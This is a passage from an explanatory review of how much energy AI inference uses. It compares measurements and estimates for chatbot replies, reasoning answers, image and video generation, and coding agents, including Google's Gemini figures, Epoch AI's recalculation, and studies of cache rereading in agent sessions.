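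Among configurations that got at least 80% of the competition problems right, GPU energy divided by the number of correct answers ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh. Some of that spread comes from hardware, because the lowest figure came from a single workstation card and the highest from eight H100s.

### Long inputs

The effect of a long input on energy use depends on the model's design and on whether the measurement includes prefill. Chkir and colleagues measured only decode, on an A100. With one request at a time, going from 128 to 1,800 tokens of context raised the energy per output token by 17–18% in two models that keep separate keys and values for every head, but by only 3–4% in two models whose heads share them. Sharing also preserved the benefit of batching. At 1,800 tokens, a batch of eight still saved more than 82% of the energy per token in the models with sharing, compared with 66–67%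 in the others.

Niu and colleagues included prefill and used longer prompts. For Llama 3 70B, increasing the input from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token. Much of the increase probably comes from prefill, since the energy for reading the whole prompt is divided among the tokens of the reply.

A model can take longer to process a long document than to write a short reply to it. In tests of a seven-billion-parameter model with 128-token replies, Wang and colleagues found that processing the input (prefill) took longer than generating the reply (decode) once the input passed about 2,000 tokens.

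### Model size

Larger models generally use more energy per token, but not in proportion to their parameters. In tests by Niu and colleagues, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters used 7.3 times as much energy per token as one with one billion. They call this growth "super-linear", although energy grew much more slowly than the number of parameters.

For mixture-of-experts models, the number of active parameters matters more than the total. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen models of nearly the same total size, one with about 3 billion active parameters and the other with all 32 billion active. The second used 3.56 times as much energy per token. But a third Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active, used more energy than the second. It did less arithmetic per token but needed more GPUs to hold its weights.

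If there aren't enough GPUs to hold a model, the operator can leave some of its weights in the server's ordinary memory and fetch them when needed. Yang and Armour tried this with two large models on a single GPU and estimated that this method used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as they would expect from models that fit in GPU memory.

A smaller model can use more energy than a larger one if its cache takes up more memory. In the 2025 tests, Microsoft's Phi-3 Small could use less energy per reply than Phi-3 Mini in large batches, even though Small has seven billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Mini. Mini's cache took up three times as much memory as Small's, so fewer requests fitted on the chip at once.

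Neither parameter count nor the number of tokens generated predicts energy use well alone. In Yang and Armour's tests, ranking models' energy use by tokens generated put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order. IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 4 26B without reasoning, and scored slightly lower. Newer models did not clearly need less energy for a given score. They scored higher on average, but models with reasoning also used more energy, and the study included few models from before mid-2025.

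### Numerical precision

Storing weights in one byte instead of two saved GPU energy in 27 of Yang and Armour's 28 comparisons, by about a quarter on average. For Llama 3 405B, Niu and colleagues found a reduction of roughly 30%, measured over the whole machine. Both groups used busy servers. Chung and colleagues tested smaller batches as well and found that one-byte weights could make things worse:

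| Batch size | Comparisons in which one byte used less energy | Median change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

Lower precision adds some work because the chip has to convert and rescale numbers during inference. In a small batch, the faster arithmetic saves too little to make up for these extra steps.

Delavande and colleagues, who ran models without batching, reported the most discouraging results for smaller number formats. During decode, one-byte whole numbers often took two to three times as much energy as four-byte numbers. Their software unpacked the weights into a larger format before each calculation, while the other groups mostly used a one-byte format that recent chips can process directly. The result is a reason for caution about using that software with few users, and doesn't contradict the savings on busy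 servers. During prefill, where arithmetic limits speed, switching from four-byte numbers to two-byte or one-byte numbers cut the energy use of larger models by up to a factor of four.

### Newer chips

Chung and colleagues compared B200s with H100s at the same response speed. For text, the newer B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The H100 did best when users needed very fast replies, because several H100s working together could handle a larger batch within the time limit.

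Yang and Armour found that changing the hardware changed how much energy the models used, but their efficiency rankings were almost identical across the four machines that ran the same set of models. A buyer can therefore learn something about the relative efficiency of models from tests on hardware other than their own.

Comparing the machines themselves is harder because their sensors cover different components. The GB10, a compact desktop system from NVIDIA, appeared to use 39% less energy than a large workstation card when the researchers read only its GPU sensor. That reading excluded the GB10's memory, while the card's reading included its own. When the researchers counted the GB10's whole chip package, it used 3% more energy than the card.

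### Images and video

Most of the image and video models in these tests use diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it gradually over several dozen steps, each a complete pass through the model. Chung and colleagues showed in 2025 that energy use is proportional to the number of steps. Larger images need more computation per step. Unlike a language model during decode, a diffusion model keeps the arithmetic units busy and runs the GPU near its maximum power, so batching has less idle capacity to fill.

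The models in the 2023 tests used a mean of 2.9 Wh per image, but the results varied widely. The median was 1.35 Wh, and the least efficient model used 11.5 Wh. Bahi estimates 1.2 Wh for a typical image after adding an allowance for the rest of the server and the building, with a range of 0.63 to 13 Wh, but this figure is based on only three estimates.

Energy per image varied by a factor of 20 among the newer image models that Chung and colleagues tested in 2026. Model size explained only part of the difference. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 denoising steps instead of 28.

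Generating video multiplies the work by the number of frames. A single clip took between 7 and 322 Wh of GPU energy on B200s. HunyuanVideo used the most, about 6,300 times the energy of the average conversational reply in the same tests, to generate 129 frames (a few seconds of video) at a height of 720 pixels. Resolution also mattered a great deal. CogVideoX 1.5, with five billion parameters, used more energy than the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, largely because its frames had more than twice as many pixels. Newer chips saved less energy than they did with text, a median of 15% for images and 4% for video.

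For models that take in images or video and reply in text, adding images to the input raised the energy per output token by a factor of 1.1 to 5.2, and adding video raised it by a factor of 1.3 to 15. With a small Qwen model, the delay came from the server's CPUs, which had to cut the images into pieces before the GPU could start. The GPU had spare memory but was idle much of the time, so a faster GPU would only have increased the idle time.

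## What operators disclose and outsiders estimate about chatbots

Laboratory tests can't cover ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so the evidence for these services comes from a few published company figures and from outside estimates based on guesses about hardware, model size and load. The best-known recent figures for a short text answer in 2025 are between about 0.2 and 0.5 Wh, but they agree less than that range suggests because they describe different things. Estimates for reasoning models still differ by a factor of ten or more.

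### Google's measurement of Gemini

Elsworth and colleagues measured Google's chatbot, Gemini Apps, while the public was using it. They first listed every model that serves the app, including the small ones that classify prompts or choose which model will answer. Google's records show which machines ran each model and for how long, and sensors on the power supplies show how much electricity the machines drew. The researchers added up the energy for each model over a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts that the model had handled:

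energy per prompt = (machine power × time allocated to the model × PUE) ÷ prompts

The allocated time includes periods when a machine is waiting for work. In May 2025, the median text prompt took 0.24 Wh.

| Component | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

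Idle machines account for a much smaller share here than in the first section's hypothetical server, which was idle for sixteen hours a day. Google moves models between machines as demand changes, so fewer machines are idle.

The researchers also calculated a narrower figure, 0.10 Wh per prompt, to compare with laboratory tests. Counting only the accelerators reduces the main figure from 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh, and including only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt reduces it further to 0.10 Wh. So even within one company, the accelerators at an average site used 1.4 times as much energy per prompt as those at the lowest-energy sites.

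Elsworth and colleagues at Google report that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. The overall drop implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than most of the outside estimates that people now dismiss as too pessimistic.

The factor of 23 may partly reflect Google's use of a median, which is the average for whichever model served the middle prompt. If Google moves most of its users from a large model to a small one, the median drops all at once, even if neither model has become more efficient. The researchers list smaller models, trained with the help of larger ones, among the reasons for the fall, but don't say how much of it those models account for. The saving is real either way, but no one should expect progress to continue at that rate.

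### Objections to the Gemini figure

Many people have objected that a median hides the most energy-intensive prompts. In MIT Technology Review's *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-author of the study, said that someone who feeds dozens of books into Gemini and asks for a detailed synopsis will probably use more energy than the median. Google's reply that a few such prompts would distort a mean is reasonable, but readers easily confuse the two measures. ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy*, an otherwise critical report, described 0.24 Wh as the energy of "the average text prompt".

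Google's figure also covers only text, as do nearly all the other published chatbot figures, so it is suitable for comparison with them. It doesn't represent everything people do with Gemini, because images and video can take far more energy.

A more serious gap is that Google didn't publish the number of prompts it counted, the length of the replies or the mix of models. Companies treat such data as trade secrets, and the study's stated purpose was to track efficiency, for which a per-prompt figure is enough. But without this data, nobody outside Google can calculate a total or tell how much of the low figure comes from efficient machines and how much from short answers by a small model.

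The last objection is to Google's emissions figure of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt. Google uses a market-based method, which credits the company for the clean electricity it buys. The main international accounting standard allows this, and Google also publishes the factor for the location-based method, which reflects the grids its data centres are connected to. At the market-based factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one prompt causes about 0.023 grams of emissions, and making the hardware adds about 0.010. At the location-based factor of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity causes about 0.083 grams, which makes the total nearly three times as high.

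The same kind of choice affects Google's water figure of 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops. Mukherjee (2026) pointed out in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that the figure covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power plants use. Outside researchers use a figure of about 3.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for an average American power supply. At that rate, the power plants would add about 0.75 millilitres, bringing the total to roughly twenty drops.

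### OpenAI and Mistral

OpenAI has published much less. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post, quoted on Willison's weblog, that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He compared this to "what an oven would use in a little over one second" but did not explain how the figure was calculated. Mytton's *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* lists some of the missing details: the model and period the figure covers, whether it includes images and documents, and whether it counts cooling, storage and networks.

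If "average" has its usual meaning, OpenAI's figure is a mean and Google's is a kind of median. The two numbers therefore can't show which company's chatbot is more efficient.

In July 2025, the French company Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of Mistral Large 2, a model that anyone can download. It produced the analysis with the consulting firm Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French environment agency. According to a summary by Elsworth and colleagues, a 400-token response causes emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumes 45 millilitres of water. Mistral did not publish the energy per response, which is hard to work out from the emissions. If all the emissions came from electricity at Google's location-based factor, the response would take 3.3 Wh. At 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, a figure researchers have used for French electricity, it would take 20 Wh. Life-cycle emissions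 also include some from making the hardware, so even the lower estimate could be too high.

These three companies are still the only ones with per-query figures among the sources of TokWatt, a database Bahi compiled in October 2026. The newest figure dates from August 2025, so they all describe models that are more than a year old.

### How 3 watt-hours became 0.3

For about two years, the usual figure for the energy used by a ChatGPT request was 3 Wh. De Vries (2023) derived it in two ways in a short commentary, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*.

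The first estimate starts from a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google had said in 2009 that a search used 0.3 Wh, so the estimate is 3 Wh. This is weak evidence because the chairman was talking about cost, which also includes the price of the chips, and the search figure was already 14 years old.

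For the second, de Vries used an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers with eight A100 chips each to run ChatGPT. At a maximum of 6.5 kilowatts per server, they would use 564 megawatt-hours a day. SemiAnalysis also estimated 195 million requests a day, which gives 2.9 Wh per request. De Vries wrote "at most", but others usually left that out when they repeated the number.

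A measurement of the open model BLOOM seemed to support it: the model had used 914 kWh for 230,768 requests, or about 4 Wh each. But BLOOM ran as a research project that handled around 558 requests an hour without batching, so its machines operated very differently from those of a busy service.

Epoch AI went through the calculation again in early 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

1. GPT-4o probably had about 200 billion parameters. Epoch AI took the high end of its range, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter were active for each token, which makes 100 billion.
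2. A reply of 500 tokens, at two operations per active parameter, takes 100 trillion operations.
3. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on two-byte numbers. At a tenth of that speed, it needs about one second.
4. With its share of the server and the building, an H100 draws up to 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.

One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh.

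| Assumption | De Vries, using SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Input tokens | 4,000 | a short question, not counted |
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 500 |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
| Power per chip, with share of server | about 800 W (maximum) | 1,050 W (70% of maximum, building included) |
| Energy per request | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh |

The shorter reply lowers the estimate by a factor of four and the smaller model by a factor of 1.75, for a combined factor of seven. The newer chip and the remaining assumptions account for the rest of the tenfold difference. Most of the fall from 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh therefore came from correcting the assumed request, and only part came from technical progress between 2023 and 2025.

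Several of Epoch AI's assumptions deliberately erred toward high energy use. For example, the average reply in a large collection of chatbot conversations was under 270 tokens, and using that length would roughly halve the estimate. Other plausible assumptions gave results from 0.1 Wh up to between 1 and 4 Wh. The tenfold allowance for slow-running chips affects the estimate most, and it is based mainly on the price evidence described earlier.

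Long inputs take more energy. Epoch AI estimated 2.5 Wh for a question about a 10,000-token document and 40 Wh for one of 100,000 tokens, about 200 pages. These figures assume the standard method, in which the model compares every token with every other, so ten times the text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Google was already offering models that accept a million tokens or more, presumably with a more efficient method, so 40 Wh may well be too high for a modern service. The model also uses this energy only once per document, because the key-value cache stores the results for later questions.

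### Inferring energy from response speed

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy of 30 models without needing to know their size exactly. They used public measurements of how quickly each commercial service responds, and multiplied the time by an assumed share of a server's power:

energy = (wait for the first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × power per request × PUE

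One estimate for a large closed model assumes that a server with eight H100 GPUs handles eight requests at once, so each request accounts for an eighth of the server's power. With further assumptions about how hard the chips work, the estimate comes to about 0.73 kilowatts per request, including the building's overhead.

A GPT-4o reply of 300 tokens took 0.42 Wh by this method. With an input of 10,000 tokens and an output of 1,500, the reasoning models took far more, at 39 Wh for OpenAI's o3 and 34 Wh for DeepSeek-R1. At 0.73 kilowatts, 0.42 Wh is about two seconds of use and 39 Wh is more than three minutes.

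Some of that is surely real, since reasoning models write thousands of hidden tokens. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a 300-token answer takes 24 Wh with DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 Wh with DeepSeek-V3, although R1 is a reasoning version of V3 and the same size.

But the method counts every delay as energy use, whatever caused it. If a request waits in a queue, the formula still counts it as using an eighth of a server. A reply can even be slow because it was processed in a large batch, which lowers the energy used per reply. Epoch AI noted that a company can serve a model more cheaply by generating its tokens more slowly, and that GPT-4o mini was rather slow for a small model. Jegham and colleagues took the same slowness as a sign that GPT-4o mini ran on old A100 chips, and so estimated that it used about as much energy as the full GPT-4o. Response times alone can't show which explanation is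 right.

The researchers' own results give some idea of the error. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, and the researchers assumed the same hardware for both. Yet they estimated that a short reply uses 1.10 Wh with Llama 3.1 and 0.25 Wh with Llama 3.3. The difference must come almost entirely from how fast the services happened to respond.

The estimate also depends on the assumed batch size of eight. Jegham and colleagues argue that services keep batches below 16 so that users get quick replies. But in the laboratory tests, servers with batches in the hundreds still produced text faster than most people read. Going from a batch of four to eight cut the estimated energy by about 45%, and going from eight to 16 cut it by another 43%. Extrapolating that pattern to a batch of 64 would lower the figure for o3 from 39 Wh to about 7 Wh.

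The researchers, however, left out idle chips, which lowers their estimate. Their figures for o3 varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 20 Wh. Peters (2025), in *How much energy does AI really use?*, mentions another outside estimate of up to 40 Wh per prompt for GPT-5, also made without OpenAI's internal data.

In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, which works on companies' emissions accounts, introduced CLEER, a newer approach intended to avoid some of these problems. According to the group's *CLEER Dashboard*, its researchers measure open models on known hardware, find those whose observed performance is closest to a closed model's, and use their power measurements to estimate the closed model's energy per token. This replaces an assumed power draw with a measured one, though someone still has to decide which open model is a good match. The default settings also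 assume a PUE of 1.45, an American average, which alone makes the result a third higher than it would be with Google's 1.09.

### Simulating a busy server

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, published in *Joule* in 2026, estimates energy per token from the whole server's output instead of one user's waiting time. Oviedo and colleagues used published benchmarks of how many tokens per second a fully loaded server writes for all its users together, and divided the server's power by that number.

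In one of these benchmarks, a server with eight H100s ran Llama 3.1 405B and generated 2,050 tokens per second. At 70% of its maximum power, the server would draw about 7.1 kilowatts and use 3.5 joules per token. A 300-token reply would then take 0.29 Wh, or 0.35 Wh if the building's overhead adds a fifth to the server's consumption.

Inputs vary between services, so Oviedo and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly chosen values. Server power mostly ranged from 40% to 90% of the maximum and PUE from 1.05 to 1.40. Half the replies were shorter than 300 tokens, with a few much longer. To approximate large closed models, they pooled the results for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

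For long replies, with a median length of 5,000 tokens, the median energy use was 3.91 Wh. This figure is probably somewhat low, because the researchers assumed that a server would run at the same speed regardless of reply length, but real servers slow down as the key-value cache fills.

All the authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and has an interest in low figures. But they used only public benchmarks and specifications, so anyone can repeat the calculation with other inputs.

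They conclude that well-known higher figures overstate the energy of large services by a factor of 4 to 20, mainly because those figures omit batching. For instance, the AI Energy Score measured Llama 3.1 70B one request at a time, and its result is about 1.0 Wh after an adjustment for numerical precision, compared with an estimated 0.09 Wh on a busy server. Yang and Armour's comparison of single requests with full loads supports the general point.

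The paper also compares its estimates with figures from busy services. Nearly all of those figures fall within the middle half of the simulated results, but this is a fairly easy test to pass because the top of that range is almost four times the bottom.

Chung and colleagues measured 7.45 Wh for a long DeepSeek-R1 answer on B200 chips. Oviedo and colleagues converted this to 20.9 Wh on H100s by multiplying it by 2.8, the speed advantage of a B200. But a B200 also draws more power, so it saves less energy than its speed alone would suggest. Chung and colleagues found a median energy saving of 35% for text, which would make the H100 figure about 11.5 Wh. That is close to the 10.6 Wh from the simulation and well below the 24 to 34 Wh that Jegham and colleagues inferred from response times.

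The researchers expect further savings from techniques that companies had already begun to use. Better hardware alone would lower the median from 0.31 Wh to 0.16 Wh, better serving software alone to 0.11 Wh, and better models alone to 0.08 Wh. Together, they could cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. Multiplying the savings assumes that they mostly don't overlap, and the hardware estimate looks a little optimistic because a 35% saving is a factor of 1.5, at the bottom of the paper's range of 1.5 to 2.5.

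### Why a billion queries use more than a billion medians

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a service answering a billion queries a day uses 0.73 gigawatt-hours a day, more than twice the 0.31 gigawatt-hours that a billion queries would use at 0.31 Wh each.

Total energy use depends on the mean energy per query, not the median. The paper doesn't state the mean, but its other numbers imply about 0.56 Wh, or 1.8 times the median. Most of the gap comes from the assumed spread of reply lengths, whose mean is 1.44 times their median. The rest comes from mixing models with different energy use and from variation in power and PUE.

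The researchers then multiply the total by 1.31 for equipment that the simulation of a single server leaves out:

- 1.08 for uneven demand. They assume that the load rises and falls between 50% and 100% over the day, while a server draws 2.7 kilowatts even with nothing to do.
- 1.10 for the network that connects the servers.
- 1.10 for spare servers.

Together, 0.31 × 1.8 × 1.31 gives 0.73 Wh per query.

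If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the daily total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. That total implies that reasoning queries use about 8 Wh each on average, twice their median, and account for roughly 60% of the energy. The total therefore depends far more on the share of reasoning queries than on whether an ordinary query uses 0.24 Wh or 0.34 Wh.

### One database, one boundary

Bahi collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources for TokWatt and converted them to a common boundary that includes the accelerators, the rest of the server and the building's overhead. Bahi multiplies accelerator-only figures by 1.72 and figures that count the server but not the building by 1.13. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 110 needed no change or gave too little information to make one. The conversion removes little of the disagreement between the estimates.

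Choosing comparable estimates does much more. TokWatt has 33 values for a short chat answer, and they run from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. The lowest belongs to a model with eight billion parameters, and the highest is de Vries's estimate from 2023. Bahi selected seven that describe the main model of a large chatbot service, or something similar, and took their median, 0.34 Wh, as the reference value. The reported ranges extend from 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. Five of the seven values, from five different groups, lie within a factor of 1.8 of one another:

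| Source | Energy | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Average for the model that served Google's middle prompt, with idle machines |
| Epoch AI | 0.30 Wh | GPT-4o reply of 500 tokens |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Median simulated reply from a large model |
| Altman, for OpenAI | 0.34 Wh | Average ChatGPT query, boundary unknown |
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 Wh | GPT-4o reply of 300 tokens, without idle machines |

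The estimates agree partly by chance. For a 300-token reply, Epoch AI's method would give 0.18 Wh, less than half the figure from Jegham and colleagues for the same model and length. Google's 0.24 Wh is an average over all the prompts to one model and includes idle machines, so it is more comparable to the 0.73 Wh per query in Oviedo and colleagues' daily total than to their median. The median of the seven values is OpenAI's own figure, the only one with no stated method.

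Even so, it would be surprising if a fleet measurement and three quite different calculations were all wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, so 3 Wh is very unlikely for an ordinary short answer in 2025. These results don't show that 0.34 Wh is more accurate than 0.2 or 0.6 Wh, and the models have changed since. In mid-2026, Epoch AI wrote that an American household would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1% to its daily electricity use of about 29,000 Wh. That implies up to 0.7 Wh per message, more than twice its estimate from early 2025.

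There is less evidence on the energy used by reasoning answers. TokWatt's reference value is 4.7 Wh per answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from Jegham and colleagues, and the tenth is the 3.91 Wh from Oviedo and colleagues. The nine share an assumed batch size and a method of converting delays into energy, so they amount to little more than one estimate.

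In separate laboratory tests by Chung and colleagues, open models running on B200s used 1.3 Wh of GPU energy to answer a science question with reasoning, or about 2.2 Wh after multiplying by 1.72. A few watt-hours is therefore a sensible guess for a typical reasoning answer. The much higher estimates could still be right for the longest answers from the largest models, but the estimates for closed models such as o3 depend mostly on how long a user had to wait.

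## Measured runs and usage logs of AI agents

The chatbot figures describe one question and one reply. An agent fixing a bug may call the model many times before it finishes or stops without a fix. Published figures for one such job range from a few watt-hours to more than 800 watt-hours. Most of the evidence comes from programming agents, partly because they keep detailed logs.

### How one instruction becomes many model calls

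A language model only produces text. To look at a file, it writes a request for a tool, and software outside the model carries out the request and sends back the result. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, traced this process in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up almost 20,000 tokens before the user types anything. When Couch asked it to get familiar with a project, the model requested a list of files and a search, then requested more after receiving the results, so one short message led to five to ten very long requests to the model.

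Each call includes the whole conversation so far. If an agent starts with C tokens and every call adds another a tokens, then over n calls the model receives:

total input = n × C + a × n(n − 1)/2

If an agent's first call contains 20,000 input tokens and each later call adds 1,000, 50 calls use about 2.2 million input tokens in total. Only 69,000 of them are new, and the other 97% are repeated from earlier calls. Doubling the number of calls would more than triple the total.

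The service can usually take the repeated text from its key-value cache, but the chip still has to read that cache for every token it generates. Anthropic bills the repeated tokens as "cache reads", at a tenth of the normal input price.

Real logs look much like the invented example. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026, with 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens. That is about 58 calls per session and 125,000 tokens per call. In *CacheWise* (2026), a study of similar traffic, tool results triggered 20 times as many requests as users did.

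Most of the input to programming agents is cached in published measurements. *TraceLab* (2026) is a study of these agents with a public data set covering 43 developers, and a recount in *TokTier* (2026) put the cached share of its input at 95.7%. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports 99.3% for one organisation's use of Anthropic's Opus model. The share falls after a break because caches expire. In the TraceLab data, the cached share of a call averaged 96% if less than a minute had passed since the previous one, but 17% after more than an hour. The first call after a long break therefore usually has to process most of the conversation again.

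Energy per prompt is a poor measure of an AI agent's energy use, because the same five-word message can trigger three calls in a small project and hundreds in a large one.

### An agent on a metered server

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a whole server while an agent worked one at a time through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. The server had two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

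The average task used 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh. The server drew 1,406 watts on average, so a task lasted about 35 minutes. The GPUs accounted for 56% of the energy. Together they drew about 800 watts while the model was running and about 150 watts while the agent was using a tool, when the CPUs were still busy running commands and tests. Steps tended to take longer, and so use more energy, as the context grew.

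Luo and colleagues also ran other work on the same machine:

| Work | Energy per output token |
|---|---|
| Chat, 16 requests arriving per second | 0.92 J |
| Chat, one request arriving per second | 2.96 J |
| Competition mathematics with reasoning, one problem at a time | 29.8 J |
| Programming agent, one task at a time | 58.4 J |

The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the busy chat service, mostly because its requests were not batched. The mathematics problems, which had short inputs and involved no tools, still used 32 times as much energy per token as busy chat. The agent's long context and pauses for tools account for the remaining factor of roughly two.

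The chat figure may be somewhat too low. The server produced 1,494 tokens per second with about 20 requests in progress, or about 75 per request, while a single mathematics problem run alone produced only 48. A request shouldn't run faster in a batch than alone, so the batches were probably larger than reported or the throughput was lower.

830 Wh is the right figure for someone running this agent alone on a similar server. A shared service would batch the calls of many agents, and its GPUs would work for other users while one agent waited for a test to finish. Dividing by the full factor of 32 gives 26 Wh, which is too low because long conversations fill the memory with cache and leave room for fewer requests. Yang and Armour's average factor of 6.6 between single requests and a full load would give about 125 Wh. A figure between 26 and 125 Wh seems reasonable for this model. Commercial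 agents often use larger models, which would raise the figure.

### One log, two estimates

Outsiders can't meter a commercial service, but they can count an agent's tokens and multiply them by an estimate of the energy per token. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, did this for one engineer who used Claude Code for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. The logs cover 42 sessions, 752 tasks and 0.99 billion tokens:

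| Kind of token | Share |
|---|---|
| Cached text, read again | 94.8% |
| New text, processed and stored in the cache | 4.9% |
| Output | 0.4% |
| Other new input | 0.02% |

The researchers estimated the energy in two ways. EcoLogits, an open-source calculator that bases GPU energy on output tokens alone, gave about 10 kWh. Their own method, which also includes processing new text and reading the cache, gave about 250 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh depending on the assumed size of the models.

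A typical call shows where the factor of 25 comes from. It had 804 new tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens, which is less than a page of text. For each output token, the chip has to read the stored keys and values of about 154,000 earlier tokens, which makes 60 million reads for the whole reply. The estimate for this call is 0.71 Wh with EcoLogits and 11.5 Wh with the new method. The new method's estimate drops to 0.66 Wh if cached tokens are assumed to use no energy.

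No measurements at such context lengths support either method. EcoLogits gives the same GPU energy for a context of 1,000 tokens as for one of 300,000, which can't be right. Vartziotis and colleagues had checked their own method only on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens. They also timed three open models and found that the time per output token rose almost linearly with context length. This supports including energy for rereading the context, but doesn't show how many joules to include. If each read uses only as much energy as an H100 needs to read memory at full speed, their lowest estimate falls from 105 to 33 kWh. They describe their figures as "at or towards the high end of the plausible range".

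### An independent check on the cost of rereading

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for GPU energy from the arithmetic and memory traffic in a model, then fitted its four constants to measurements of 13 open models on H100s. For a single model it reduces to:

energy = A × new input tokens + B × output tokens × (context + half the output) + D × output tokens

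The terms cover prefill, reading the key-value cache, and the remaining work for each output token. A, B and D depend on the model's design. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published constants give A = 0.0178 joules, B = 0.0000341 joules and D = 0.025 joules.

The researchers applied this to the median GitHub Copilot request, which has 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 tokens of output. Prefill of the 5,000 new tokens uses 89 joules, reading the cache uses 574, and the rest uses 6, for a total of 669 joules (0.19 Wh). Caching cuts the request's energy use by nearly two thirds, from 1,788 joules, but reading the cache still accounts for 86% of the total.

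The formula is based on measurements of inputs up to 4,096 tokens, so applying it to 68,000 is a long extrapolation, but a calculation from the hardware gives a similar answer. Llama 3.1 8B caches 131 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or 8.9 gigabytes for the whole context. An H100 needs 2.7 milliseconds to read that much, which at 700 watts is 1.9 joules per output token, compared with 2.3 joules from the formula. This suggests that rereading the context uses only a little more energy than the memory traffic requires, and it supports the lower part of the range from Vartziotis and colleagues. The comparison is not conclusive, because the formula covers small dense models on a single GPU, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much cache Claude models need per token.

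Because of this rereading, energy use also depends on how the user divides work into sessions. In the engineer's longer sessions, the cached text per call grew from 70,000 to 372,000 tokens on average, but within a task it grew by a factor of only 1.4. Most of what the model reread was left over from earlier tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for every task would have cut energy use by up to 61%. The real saving would be smaller, since the agent would sometimes have to find the same information again.

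The researchers also found that Claude Code's main log undercounts tokens when the tool hands part of a job to a subagent, a separate copy with its own conversation. The log records only the subagent's last call, and the subagents used ten times as many tokens as it showed for them. Including all the calls the researchers could recover raised the energy estimate by only 5%, because the engineer rarely used subagents and most of the subagents' calls went to a small model.

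### Estimates from two heavy users

Couch converted tokens to energy more simply, starting from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a question about a 100,000-token document. Couch assumed that energy per token scales with Anthropic's prices, which are five times as high for output as for input, and got 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Cache reads, at a tenth of the input price, came to 39 Wh per million. By these rates, the median session, with 24 requests and 592,439 tokens, used 41 Wh, and a median working day with two or three agents running at once used 1,300 Wh.

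Couch calls the method "napkin math". Prices depend on business decisions as well as electricity, and the 40 Wh figure is probably too high. As a rough check, multiplying Couch's energy per dollar by Anthropic's yearly revenue gives about 85 megawatts for inference. The researcher behind the 40 Wh figure thought the company used more than 80 megawatts. The two estimates are close, but both involve much guesswork.

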